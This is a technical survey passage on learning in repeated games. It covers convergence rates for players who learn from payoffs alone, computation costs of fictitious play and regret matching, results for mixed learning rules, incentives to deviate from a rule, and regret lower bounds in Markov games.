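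To guarantee good play in the last round, the players have to explore without playing badly. Research on this assumes that they do not know the payoff table and learn it from noisy payoffs. If each player independently picks a random action in a share e of rounds, some cells of the table come up only when both explore, so the estimates of those cells have errors of about 1/(e√T) after T rounds. Exploration also adds about e to the gap in every round. The best balance is e = T^(−1/4), which gives a gap of about T^(−1/4).

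A lone learner can avoid this by dropping actions that look bad. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-action game to explain why players in a game cannot. Both players' third actions form a near-equilibrium with a gap of 2ε, where ε is small and unknown. To measure ε, one player must use its second action while the other uses its third, but the opponent could punish the second action with a loss of 1. If the players drop the second action early, they never learn how good the third one is.

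Hait and colleagues instead make every action rarer the worse it looks. The players divide time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, they solve the estimated game with an added penalty called a log-barrier, γ times the sum of log(1/p) over all the probabilities p. The penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. For a lone learner, an action that looks worse than the best one by Δ gets a probability below γ/Δ. Trying it therefore lowers the average payoff by less than γ per round, however bad it is. In games the proof is much harder, but the result is the same T^(−1/2) rate as for average play, with high probability in every round. After a million rounds, the players have changed their strategies only about 20 times.

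With d actions per player, Hait and colleagues' bound on the gap is about d²/√T. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, lowers it to about √(d/T) and notes that no rule can improve on this except in logarithmic factors, because a game where the opponent's choice makes no difference is as hard as choosing among d slot machines. For ten actions and a gap of 0.01, this cuts the number of rounds from the order of 10⁸ to 10⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. The players exchange no messages, but each calculates the other's strategy from the actions and payoffs that both see. That calculation is right only if the opponent runs the same rule, so the guarantee holds only in self-play.

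### Payoffs alone: why a good opponent teaches little

When players see only their own payoffs, no-regret rules such as EXP3 still bring average play towards equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2). Fiegel and colleagues prove that the strategies played in the last round cannot converge as fast, using a pair of games with two actions per player. Each entry in the payoff matrices is the probability that the column player wins a round.

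| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, game A | 0.617 | 0.383 |
| Row 1, game B | 0.717 | 0.283 |
| Row 2, both games | 0.333 | 0.667 |

In both games, the column player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each column half the time. The row player should play row 1 with probability 0.59 in game A and 0.43 in game B, so it has to find out which game it is in.

If the column player uses exactly 1/2, the row player loses half its rounds in both games, whichever row it chooses, so it learns nothing about which game it is playing. It learns only when the column player departs from equilibrium, and it learns less from smaller departures. The table below gives the number of times the row player must play row 1 before the difference between the games equals two standard errors, and the column player's loss per round against a best response.

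| Column player's probability of column 1 | Row 1 loses in game A | Row 1 loses in game B | Plays of row 1 needed | Cost to the column player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 100 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.523 | 0.543 | 2,500 | 0.033 |
| 0.51 | 0.502 | 0.504 | 250,000 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never enough | 0 |

If the row player saw which column was played, it could compare payoffs cell by cell. Row 1's payoffs differ by 0.1 between the games in each column, so about 100 plays of row 1 would be enough to tell the games apart, however close the column player's probabilities stayed to 1/2.

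The general bound follows from the same trade-off. Let the two games differ by a small amount ε, and let δ be the column player's distance from 1/2. Row 1's average payoffs in the two games then differ in proportion to δε, and the row player can detect this difference in T rounds only if T(δε)² is at least about 1. To keep the gap below g in both games, the row player must detect an ε of about g. If the gap must also stay below g in every round, the column player can move only about g away from 1/2. Substituting g for both ε and δ shows that Tg⁴ must be at least about 1, so the gap is at least about T^(−1/4).

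The bound is weaker if only the expected gap has to be small. The column player can then move far from 1/2 in a share g of the rounds and stay close to it in the rest. This gives Tg³ ≥ 1, and the gap can fall as T^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues' theorem holds even if the players agree on random numbers in advance. It requires that nobody observes the column player's actions, and they admit ruling out communication is hard to define precisely, since a player could in principle signal through its choices.

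The table below shows the number of rounds needed to reach a gap of 0.01 at each rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, and how long those rounds would take a device that plays 1,000 rounds per second.

| Condition | What comes close to equilibrium | Best proven rate | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged strategies | Last play | 1/T | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| Seen actions | Last play | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
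| Payoffs alone | Average play | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Payoffs alone | Last play, expected gap | T^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |
| Payoffs alone | Last play, with high probability | T^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 | 28 hours |

### Algorithms that reach the bound

In 2023, the best proven rate for the strategies played in the last round, with payoffs alone, was T^(−1/8) with high probability, which means 10¹⁶ rounds for a gap of 0.01. Cai and colleagues improved it to T^(−1/5) in 2025 by adapting their averaging method. The players no longer receive expected payoffs, so they estimate them by keeping their strategies fixed for a block of rounds. Block k must last about k⁴ rounds because the recovery step multiplies every estimation error by k. After k blocks, about k⁵ rounds have passed and the gap is about 1/k, which gives the T^(−1/5) rate.

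Fiegel and colleagues reached the limit in the same year with two algorithms, each with a drawback. In one, a shared random number makes the players experiment in the same rounds. The players run a variant of EXP3 in these learning rounds and play its average strategies in the others. If a share p of rounds is for learning, the average strategies have a gap of about 1/√(pT), and the learning rounds add about p to the expected gap. Setting p = T^(−1/3) gives the optimal rate for the expected gap. The drawback is that the players must share the random number and compute the average strategies almost every round.

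Their other algorithm needs no averages. It damps the cycling by penalising strategies that move away from uniform play. The penalty's strength is about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the designer must fix T in advance, and the guarantee is weak before the end. In a run planned for 100 million rounds, the algorithm guarantees a gap of about 0.01 at the end and about 0.1 after one million rounds, but nothing in the first 10,000.

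*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* removed these drawbacks in April 2026. Each player follows its own payoff estimates, with a log-barrier penalty that shrinks as t^(−1/4). Earlier proofs showed that play approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, which moves whenever the penalty changes. The new proof tracks how strongly the penalised payoffs still push players to change their strategies, which allows the penalty to shrink during play.

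The log-barrier also limits how much a strategy can change when dividing a payoff by a small probability, as in EXP3, produces a huge estimate. It bounds the change in every round, whereas the usual entropy penalty bounds it only on average. The resulting gap is about T^(−1/4) in every round, with high probability and without any shared random number. The proof does not compute its constants, which the paper conjectures are high in theory but reasonable in practice. Zhang works out from the proof that the gap grows with the square of the number of actions. With ten actions, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take roughly 10¹⁶ rounds, so the guarantee is of little use for any game that players could finish.

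*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to games with states, in which actions also determine what the players face next. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for players who choose from a continuous range of strategies. These players receive the expected payoff of the whole mixed strategy rather than the payoff of one random draw, so the result is not directly comparable with the others.

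### What a round costs

Some rules need far more computation per round than others, so the number of rounds alone does not determine the total computation. With ten players and four actions each, a fictitious player who keeps separate beliefs about each opponent must average its payoff over all 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of the others' actions. Repeating this for each of its own four actions takes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 payoff terms per round. A player using regret matching evaluates four payoffs, one for each of its own actions against what the others have just done. Individual Q-learning updates only its estimate for the action it played.

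| Rule | Computing per player per round | Numbers each player stores | Information or messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, separate beliefs | 1,048,576 payoff terms | 36 counts | Sees 9 actions |
| Fictitious play, one pooled list, symmetric payoffs | 880 payoff terms | 4 frequencies | Sees its neighbours' actions |
| Fictitious play on joint play | 4 payoffs | 4 totals | Sees 9 actions |
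| Regret matching, one total per action | 4 payoffs | 4 totals | Sees 9 actions |
| Regret matching, one total per switch | 4 payoffs | 12 totals | Sees 9 actions |
| Regret matching from payoffs alone | 6 updates | 12 totals | Sees its own payoff |
| Regret matching with pooled regrets | 6 updates, plus averaging the neighbours' tables | 16 regrets | Sees its own payoff and sends 16 numbers to each neighbour |
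| Individual Q-learning or EXP3 | 1 update | 4 estimates or totals | Sees its own payoff |
| Optimistic weights with exchanged probabilities | 1,048,576 payoff terms | 4 totals, or 8 numbers with averaging | Sends 4 numbers to each of 9 players |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | 1,048,576 outcomes, once for all ten players | 8 numbers per player | None, since one program holds every strategy |

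These figures leave out the small amount of computation needed to turn totals into probabilities. They also apply only if a player can calculate payoffs from a formula. Without a formula, each player would need a payoff table with 1,048,576 entries for every rule compared here except those that learn from payoffs alone.

Exchanging strategies does not shorten this sum. A player who receives the exact probabilities of nine others still has to average over all the combinations, unless somebody else sends the expected payoffs. The sum can be much shorter if the designer uses the structure of the game. When payoffs depend only on how many of the others choose each action, as in Eksin and Ribeiro's symmetric games, the nine other players can be distributed over four actions in only 220 ways, which gives 880 terms. If a radio's payoff depends only on how many others share its channel, 40 terms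 are enough, one for each of ten possible numbers on each of four channels. The player then also has to calculate the probability of each number, which is easy if it assumes that everyone draws from the same pooled list.

Tracking joint play works for any payoff function. The player treats the other nine as a single opponent and considers how often each combination of their actions has occurred. Fictitious play can do this without storing the combinations, by keeping one payoff total for each of the player's own actions. Updating the totals takes four payoff evaluations per round. Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma called this joint strategy fictitious play. They proved that it reaches a pure Nash equilibrium in potential games if players sometimes randomly repeat their last action and are never indifferent between two actions.

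The totals also reflect any correlation between the other players' actions. Separate counts lose that correlation, as with the two radios that always collide.

Less computation per round doesn't always mean less in total. In a two-player zero-sum game with ten actions each, a player using exchanged probabilities computes 100 payoff terms per round, so the optimistic rule's bound of 921 rounds for a gap of 0.01 comes to 92,100 terms. Regret matching evaluates only ten payoffs per round, but its bound of 400,000 rounds brings the total to four million. With ten players, regret matching needs less computation, because the number of terms in the exact sum grows exponentially with the number of players, while regret matching still evaluates one payoff per action.

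## Proofs for agents that run different learning rules

The fastest rates for zero-sum games hold only if both players run the same algorithm, which two radios from different manufacturers will rarely do. But a player using a no-regret rule such as regret matching or EXP3 keeps its regret per round near zero whatever the others do. So even if players use different no-regret rules, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every game. In the channel game, at most half the transmissions then fail in the long run.

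In two-player zero-sum games, the players' payoffs cancel, so the exploitability gap of their average play equals the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds. If a regret matcher plays against an EXP3 player, their average play therefore approaches Nash equilibrium.

This argument does not cover fictitious play or individual Q-learning. An opponent who can predict a fictitious player's next move can keep that player's regret high forever, and a Q-learner with a fixed amount of randomness always has some smoothing error. The argument only partly covers the switching form of regret matching, because Cahn proved that rule's guarantee only for opponents whose reactions to any single action fade.

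### One update rule with three settings

Arslantas and colleagues cover these rules by writing them as one rule with three settings. The setting θ is the player's chance of seeing the opponent's action in a given round, β is the amount of randomness in its choices, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. The player keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each of its actions pays, and each round goes like this:

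1. If β is zero, play the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise choose with the softmax probabilities P(a).
2. If the opponent's action b is visible, move every estimate towards what that action would have earned: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(u(a, b) − Q(a)).
3. If it is not visible, move only the estimate of the action just played towards the payoff received, with the larger step α/P(a), capped at 1.

| Chance of seeing the action (θ) | Randomness (β) | Resulting rule |
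|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fictitious play |
| 1 | Above 0 | Smooth fictitious play |
| 0 | Above 0 | Individual Q-learning |
| Between 0 and 1 | Above 0 | A mixture, for a player who sometimes misses the action |

A radio with unreliable detection belongs in the last row. It has to randomise because, in rounds where it fails to detect what the others did, it can learn about an action only by playing it.

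Their theorem allows the two players to differ in all three settings. In a two-player zero-sum game, average play converges with probability one to a Nash equilibrium if neither player randomises, and otherwise to a point near an equilibrium. The step sizes must shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and their ratio must converge to a positive number. Steps of 1/t and 2/t qualify, but steps of 1/t and t^(−0.8) do not, because their ratio goes to zero. Average play weights each round by the step size, so with α = 1/t it is the ordinary frequency of each action.

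### A fictitious player against a Q-learner

In matching pennies, suppose the matcher uses fictitious play and sees every coin, while the mismatcher uses individual Q-learning and sees only its own payoffs. So far both have shown heads 60% of the time, and the Q-learner's payoff estimates are accurate. The matcher's payoff estimates are 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, and the Q-learner's are −0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.29, the matcher shows heads for certain, and the Q-learner shows heads with probability 0.2.

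| Q-learner's draw | Probability | Matcher's new estimates (heads, tails) | Q-learner's new estimates (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.2 | 0.208, −0.208 | −0.24, 0.20 |
| Tails | 0.8 | 0.188, −0.188 | −0.20, 0.21 |
| Average over both | | 0.192, −0.192 | −0.208, 0.208 |

A mismatcher who had seen the matcher's coin would have moved to exactly −0.208 and 0.208, the Q-learner's average.

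The Q-learner now leans further towards tails, and after about 25 rounds the matcher's estimate for heads drops below its estimate for tails. The matcher switches to tails, the Q-learner's estimates start to reverse, and the swings shrink over time as both players' frequencies approach 1/2. The Q-learner's current strategy also settles at 1/2, because both its estimates approach zero, but the matcher still plays a pure strategy in every round.

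One player's randomness can distort the other player's frequencies. In the version of matching pennies where the matcher wins 3 when both coins show heads, both players show heads with probability 1/3 at equilibrium. A fictitious matcher keeps using both sides only if they have the same expected payoff, which holds the Q-learner at exactly 1/3. But a Q-learner with β = 0.5 chooses tails twice as often as heads only if it expects a payoff 0.35 higher from tails, so the matcher has to show heads 39% of the time. The matcher ends up at the wrong frequency even though its own rule has no smoothing error.

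### Why the mixture does not matter

The proof tracks a single quantity, the exploitability gap of average play. In a zero-sum game, this is the sum of what the two players' best responses would earn. For a simple example, suppose two fictitious players in matching pennies have both shown heads 60% of the time. The matcher's best response is heads and the mismatcher's is tails. Each is worth 0.2, so the gap is 0.4.

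When they play these actions, the matcher loses 1 and the mismatcher wins 1. With α = 0.01, the matcher's 0.2 moves a hundredth of the way to −1, which gives 0.188. The mismatcher's 0.2 moves a hundredth of the way to 1, which gives 0.208. The new sum is 0.396, 1% less than before. The two payoffs in a round always sum to zero, so the gap moves towards zero by the fraction α, unless a best response changes within the step.

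Three changes extend this argument to the other mixtures:

- A softmax player acts exactly as if it earned a bonus of β times the entropy of its strategy, −Σ P(a) ln P(a), which is highest for uniform play. If the opponent pays this bonus, the game is still zero-sum, and the proof tracks the gap in the game with bonuses.
- A Q-learner's estimates may be wrong, so the proof adds each player's estimation error to the gap. On average, the estimates and the true payoffs against the opponent's average play move towards the same target by the same fraction, so the error shrinks too.
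- If one player's steps are twice as large as the other's, the proof gives that player's part of the gap half the weight, and the payoffs cancel again. This works for any fixed ratio, but if the ratio went to zero, so would the weight.

With α = 1/t, this idealised motion halves the gap each time the number of rounds doubles. Real play also includes random draws and best responses that change within a step. Arslantas and colleagues prove that these disturbances fade, but they do not prove how fast. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in 2026 that no single rate of order t^(−c) holds in every zero-sum game when both agents use fictitious play. The family includes that pairing, so no such rate can hold for the whole family.

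### Nearly zero-sum games and games with states

If the game is only nearly zero-sum, the two players' payoffs in a round no longer cancel. Let e be the largest absolute sum of the two payoffs in any cell. If the players use equal step sizes, each player's payoff at average play, including any bonuses, ends up between 4e below and 2e above the value of the game to that player. For players who always best-respond, the proof also implies that the gap of average play ends no larger than about 2e. For example, if the matcher receives an extra 0.05 whenever both coins show heads, e is 0.05 and this bound is about 0.1.

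The range widens when the players' step sizes differ. If one player's steps are twice as large as the other's, the slower player's payoff may end up 6e below its value. The bound is uninformative in the channel game. Even after subtracting 1/2 from every payoff, e is 1, so the bound on the gap is 2, the largest gap possible in that game.

Arslantas and colleagues need the nearly zero-sum case for stochastic games, in which actions also influence which stage game comes next. Each player keeps separate estimates for each state, along with a slowly changing estimate of the state's value. The player judges an action by its immediate payoff plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts. Because the players estimate these values independently, their estimates may not add up to zero, so each state's game is only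 nearly zero-sum.

An error in the estimated worths therefore distorts play, which in turn distorts the estimates. In the proof, each pass through this loop multiplies the error by up to 2γ/d, where γ is the discount factor and d is the smaller step size divided by the larger. The theorem requires γ < d/2 so that errors shrink. According to the paper's introduction, the discount factor must be small only if the players use different step sizes, but the theorem as stated requires γ < 1/2 even when the step sizes are equal. A payoff five rounds ahead then counts for less than 1/32 of an immediate one, so the theorem excludes most problems where planning matters.

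If both players always best-respond, the estimated worths converge to the correct ones. Randomness adds an error that grows quickly as γ approaches its limit. For two players with two actions each, equal steps and β = 0.002, the bound on this error is 0.017 at γ = 0.3, 0.078 at γ = 0.45 and 0.41 at γ = 0.49. Each state must also keep recurring whatever the players do, because best-responding players may never try the action that leads to it.

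### When one player learns much faster

*Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2011) gives an earlier result for players whose step sizes are not comparable. It covers two-player zero-sum games with payoff-only feedback, where a random state affects each payoff but the players' actions do not affect the state. Some learners raise an action's probability directly after a good payoff, as in Bush and Mosteller's rule. Others estimate each action's payoff and gradually move their strategy towards the softmax response.

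Two direct reinforcers cycle around the equilibrium of matching pennies, but different learning speeds can stop the cycling, as in Leslie and Collins's algorithm with one fast and one slow learner. Suppose the matcher learns slowly by direct reinforcement and the mismatcher learns quickly by softmax reinforcement. If the matcher shows heads more than half the time, the mismatcher soon settles on showing heads less than half the time. Heads then gives the matcher a lower payoff than tails, so the matcher's probability of showing heads falls back towards 1/2.

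Zhu and colleagues state that five pairings of different learning rules come close to equilibrium with probability one, provided that one player's step size shrinks much faster than the other's and both players start by giving every action some probability. Independent designers cannot easily arrange such a difference in step sizes. Every pairing includes at least one softmax learner. They work through the case of a direct reinforcer against a softmax learner and extend the argument to the other pairings without separate proofs.

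Their example is a computer network whose owner decides whether to defend while an intruder decides whether to attack. At equilibrium, the intruder attacks 40% of the time and the owner defends 20% of the time. They simulated an intruder using a softmax rule against an owner using direct reinforcement, and play converged. They argue that different learning rules are natural in security because the two sides have different information and habits.

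### Agents who see only some of their neighbours

*Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) extends the analysis to networks of more than two agents. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of its payoffs.

Suppose radio A earns 1 for each of two neighbours, B and C, that is on a different channel from its own. It can detect B's channel but not C's. In one round, A and B both use channel 1, and A's total payoff is 1. A knows that B contributed nothing, so the 1 must have come from C. It keeps two sets of estimates and updates them differently:

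- For B, it moves the estimate for channel 1 towards 0 and the estimate for channel 2 towards 1, both by the fraction α, as in smooth fictitious play.
- For C, it moves only the estimate for channel 1 towards 1, with the step α/P(1), as in individual Q-learning.

A then adds the two estimates for each channel and chooses a channel with softmax probabilities. The method becomes smooth fictitious play for an agent that sees all its neighbours and Q-learning for one that sees none. A must know what it earns from each combination of its own channel and B's.

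Donmez and Sayin prove that average play converges with probability one to a Nash distribution, also called a quantal response equilibrium, no matter which neighbours each agent can see. The network's payoffs must either add up to zero or have a potential. The channel game has a potential, so this result covers radios with aligned interests, unlike the theorem for two-player zero-sum games. The proof requires all agents to use the same rule, the same β and the same step sizes. In simulations with four agents and three actions each, play converged faster the more neighbours the agents could see, but the proof gives no rate.

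### Large populations with different starting points

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, put a very large population, rather than a single agent, at each point of the network. Agents play members of neighbouring populations, and all use the same rule, called smooth regret matching. Each agent tracks its average regret for each action and applies the softmax formula to those averages. The agents differ only in their starting regrets.

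They prove that the variance of regrets within a population falls as 1/t², so a standard deviation of 1 at the start falls to 0.01 after 100 rounds. Agents in a population all face the same average opponent, so their regrets differ only because of their starting values, which matter less as the shared record grows. Each population therefore ends up with a single strategy. The strategies converge to the unique quantal response equilibrium if the network is zero-sum, or becomes zero-sum when the populations' payoffs are weighted. In potential games, they converge to a connected set of such equilibria, and the starting spread may influence which one the agents reach.

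This is weaker evidence about regret matching than the rule's name suggests, because the rule behaves like smooth fictitious play. The agent's actual payoff is subtracted equally from every action's regret, and adding the same constant to all actions doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Hu and colleagues say that the differences also fade under ordinary regret matching, but their derivation replaces each agent's regret in a round with the population's average. This replacement is harmless under the softmax rule, but under ordinary regret matching it can change which total regrets are positive, and therefore which actions the agent plays.

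### What must still match

| Result | What may differ | What must match | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret rules | The rule | Nothing, if each rule's regret bound holds against any opponent | Coarse correlated equilibrium in all games, Nash in two-player zero-sum games |
| Arslantas and colleagues | Seeing actions, randomness, step size | Step sizes up to a constant factor | Two-player zero-sum or nearly zero-sum |
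| Zhu and colleagues | The rule | At least one softmax learner, and one player much faster | Two-player zero-sum |
| Donmez and Sayin | Which neighbours each agent sees | Rule, randomness, step size | Zero-sum and potential networks |
| Hu and colleagues | Starting regrets | Rule, randomness | Weighted zero-sum and potential networks |

None of these theorems shows that a fictitious player and a regret matcher reach a Nash equilibrium of the channel game, though the pair may still do well. If both radios start on channel 1, they collide twice. From the third round on, the regret matcher's random choices give them at least a one-in-three chance per round of landing on different channels, until they first do so. This doesn't show how the pair would behave with ten channels or a third radio. In games that are neither zero-sum nor potential, no theorem can guarantee convergence for every combination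 of learning rules, because two fictitious players cycle in Shapley's game.

### Why an agent may abandon its rule

All these results assume that each agent keeps to its rule. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, ask whether an agent would want to. For games with positive payoffs, they define a rule's *rationality ratio* as the highest long-run payoff a player can get by abandoning the rule while the opponent keeps following it, divided by the player's long-run payoff when both follow it. A ratio of 1 means that a player gains nothing by abandoning the rule.

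They prove that neither fictitious play nor regret matching has any upper limit on this ratio. Their game for regret matching, with numbers filled in, works for both rules:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 50, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 51, 1 | 5, 5 |

Row 2 gives the row player a higher payoff in either column, so two learners end up at row 2 and column 2, where each earns 5. If the row player instead ignores its rule and always plays row 1, the column player learns that column 1 is its best reply, and the row player earns 50 per round. Replacing 50 and 51 with larger numbers makes the ratio between the row player's two payoffs as large as one likes.

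The row player's regret is 1 in every round, since row 2 would have given it 51, but it earns ten times as much as a player with no regret. It gains by changing the opponent's actions, which are held fixed when regret is calculated. The column player earns 2 instead of 5, even though it has learned correctly.

Gains are smaller in less extreme games. In three games that Bajaj and colleagues took from a standard game generator, abandoning fictitious play raised a player's payoff by 9%, 24% and 292%. In three others, abandoning regret matching raised a player's payoff by 24%, 31% and 64%.

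### A rule that punishes deviation

Bajaj and colleagues remove the incentive by adding a threat to each rule. The version for fictitious play has three parts:

1. The players visit every cell of the payoff table in a fixed order, so that each learns both players' payoffs.
2. They use fictitious play. Each player can calculate what the other should do next, so any other action reveals a deviation.
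3. After a deviation, the player who noticed it permanently switches to the strategy that holds the deviator's payoff as low as possible.

In the example, the column player punishes by always playing column 2. The row player can then earn at most 5, which is what it would have earned by following the rule. If nobody deviates, play converges wherever fictitious play would have converged.

It is harder to check whether a player is following regret matching, because the rule chooses actions at random. The players therefore keep their probabilities fixed for a block of rounds and compare the observed frequencies with the expected ones. The tolerance shrinks with each block, so the blocks must get longer. With Bajaj and colleagues' settings, the tenth block lasts about 1,000 rounds and the hundredth about 127,000. The players update their strategies only between blocks, so learning becomes very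 slow.

The threat works only if agents earn enough by following the rule. Their theorem requires them to earn at least as much as a deviator could against the punisher's most damaging fixed action. Two radios running fictitious play that always collide earn 0. A radio that leaves the rule earns 1/2 on average even if the punisher randomises evenly between the channels, so it gains by leaving. Matching pennies also fails the theorem's condition, because a matcher facing a fixed coin wins every round, although punishing with a random coin would remove the gain once both players know the payoffs.

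The punisher must also know the other player's payoffs. If the column player in the example sees only actions and its own payoffs, it cannot tell whether a row player who always plays row 1 is cheating or has a different payoff table in which row 1 is always better. The column player's best reply is column 1 in both cases. Bajaj and colleagues use two games of this kind to prove that no rule that reaches the equilibrium of both can keep the ratio below a fixed limit. Uncoupled rules do not use the opponent's payoffs, so they cannot provide this protection in general. Zero-sum and common-interest games may be exceptions, because a player can work out the other's payoffs from its own.

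When agents come from different designers, the threat leads to punishment of agents that are only following their own learning rules. If a Q-learner plays against the punishing version of fictitious play, its first unexpected action counts as a deviation. The other player then punishes it forever, even in a zero-sum game where the Q-learner and an ordinary fictitious player would have come close to equilibrium.

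## Proofs for a learner facing an arbitrary opponent when self-play is unavailable

The convergence proofs for mixed learning rules cover only particular families of rules, and an agent may not keep to its rule. Other proofs assume nothing about how a learner's opponents choose their actions. These matter most to designers who cannot use self-play.

### When a designer can use self-play

A designer can use self-play if they control all the learners, or if they can run a copy of every other agent's protocol in a simulator of the game. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that self-play does not apply against an arbitrary opponent, because it requires control of both sides.

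Two radios from rival makers usually fail both tests, because each maker keeps its software private and a copy goes out of date when the other radio learns something new or installs an update. Software agents that hire each other over the internet are in a similar position. Google's 2025 specification for A2A, a message standard for AI agents, lists "opaque execution" among its principles, which means that agents cooperate without sharing their plans or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent does not get the other agent's memory or model either, so it has no copy to train against.

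Training against copies of one's own agent is a poor substitute. Suppose two makers each train a pair of radios on the channel game. One pair learns that the radio switched on first takes channel 1, and the other pair learns that it takes channel 2. Each pair earns 1 per round, but a pair with one radio from each maker always collides.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Overcooked V2, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. On one layout, partners from the same self-play run scored 172 on average, while partners from separate runs of the same algorithm scored 36. The gap was much smaller when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the players as computer programs, and the corresponding scores were 198 and 191. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues note that knowledge shared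 from pretraining may help. These results concern cooperative games and give no guarantee against an opponent who does not want to cooperate.

### Markov games

Researchers usually study this problem in Markov games, another name for stochastic games, where the players' actions also influence the next state. For example, a collision might drain a radio's battery, and a radio with a low battery might earn less from its next message.

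In the episodic version, play restarts after every H steps, for K episodes in all. A player's policy gives the probability of each action at each step. A Markov policy uses only the current state and step, while a general policy may also use the episode's earlier history. V(μ, ν) is the learner's expected total payoff in an episode when it uses policy μ and the opponent uses policy ν. With more than two players, ν is the joint policy of all the others.

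In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of learning such a game. In self-play, the designer wants a good policy after as few episodes as possible. In online learning, the designer controls one player and counts that player's regret from the first episode onward.

A rule can have strong guarantees in self-play and no useful guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. In *V-Learning*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) study a rule that uses only a player's own payoffs and the states it visits. If both players in a two-player zero-sum Markov game use it, they find policies within ε of a Nash equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where H is the episode length, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions available to any player. With more players, the same number of episodes is enough for a coarse correlated equilibrium.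 The players never see each other's actions, but the proof requires them all to run the rule. When Tian and colleagues analysed a version with its self-play settings against an arbitrary opponent, their regret bound grew in proportion to K, the number of episodes, which is too weak to be useful.

In a game without states, EXP3 keeps regret over K rounds to the order of √K against any opponent. A learner in a Markov game could run EXP3 by treating each policy as a single action, but the regret bound would then grow with the square root of the number of policies. A game with 20 steps, two states at each step and two actions in each state has 2⁴⁰ policies, or about 1.1 trillion.

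### A combination lock with hidden actions

Tian and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem if the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. They measure regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight:

R(K) = max_μ Σₖ [V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)]

Here μₖ and νₖ are the policies that the two players used in episode k. Their hard game works like a combination lock. At each step the learner is in room 0 or room 1 and chooses action 0 or action 1. One of the two rooms lies on a path to a high payoff. From that room, one action leads to the next room on the path, and the other leads off it. Once off the path, the learner cannot return. Each episode starts on the path with probability 1/2. In one version, a learner that ends on the path earns 1 with probability 3/4, and a learner that ends off it earns 1 with probability 1/4.

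The correct actions depend on a secret list that stays the same in every episode. For each step, the list determines whether the correct action is to copy the number of the learner's room or to do the opposite. In every episode, the opponent randomly chooses which room is on the path at each step.

| Step | Secret list | Episode 1: room on the path | Episode 1: correct action | Episode 2: room on the path | Episode 2: correct action |
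|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that knew the list could follow it without knowing the opponent's random choices. It would stay on the path in the half of episodes that start there and earn 1/2 per episode on average. A policy with a single wrong entry always ends off the path and earns 1/4.

The learner sees rooms 0 and 1 equally often whether it is on or off the path, so the rooms do not help it find the list. Only the final payoff gives information about the list, and it depends on whether the whole list was right. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible lists, and each episode tests at most one. After 100,000 episodes, a learner has less than a 10% chance of having tried the right list, so its regret is usually about 25,000.

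Tian and colleagues prove that regret in such games is, in general, at least of the order of the smaller of √(2ᴴK) and K, where K is the number of episodes and H is the length of each. This lower bound grows in proportion to K until K reaches about 2ᴴ, and after that it is exponential in H.

This particular lock would be easy to open if the learner saw the opponent's actions. Each of the opponent's four actions is a different way of connecting the learner's two actions to the next two rooms. From a room on the path, the opponent must pick a connection that sends the learner's two actions to different rooms, and from a room off the path, it must pick one that sends both to the same room. The learner could therefore tell at each step whether it was still on the path, and could learn the list one entry at a time within a few dozen episodes.

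### Aiming for the minimax value

Tian and colleagues therefore use a weaker target, the minimax value V\*. This is the highest average payoff per episode that the learner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Regret against it is

R\*(K) = Σₖ [V\* − V(μₖ, νₖ)]

In the lock game, the opponent could keep the learner off the path in every episode, so V\* is 1/4. Every policy earns at least that much, so even a learner who never finds the list has no regret by this measure.

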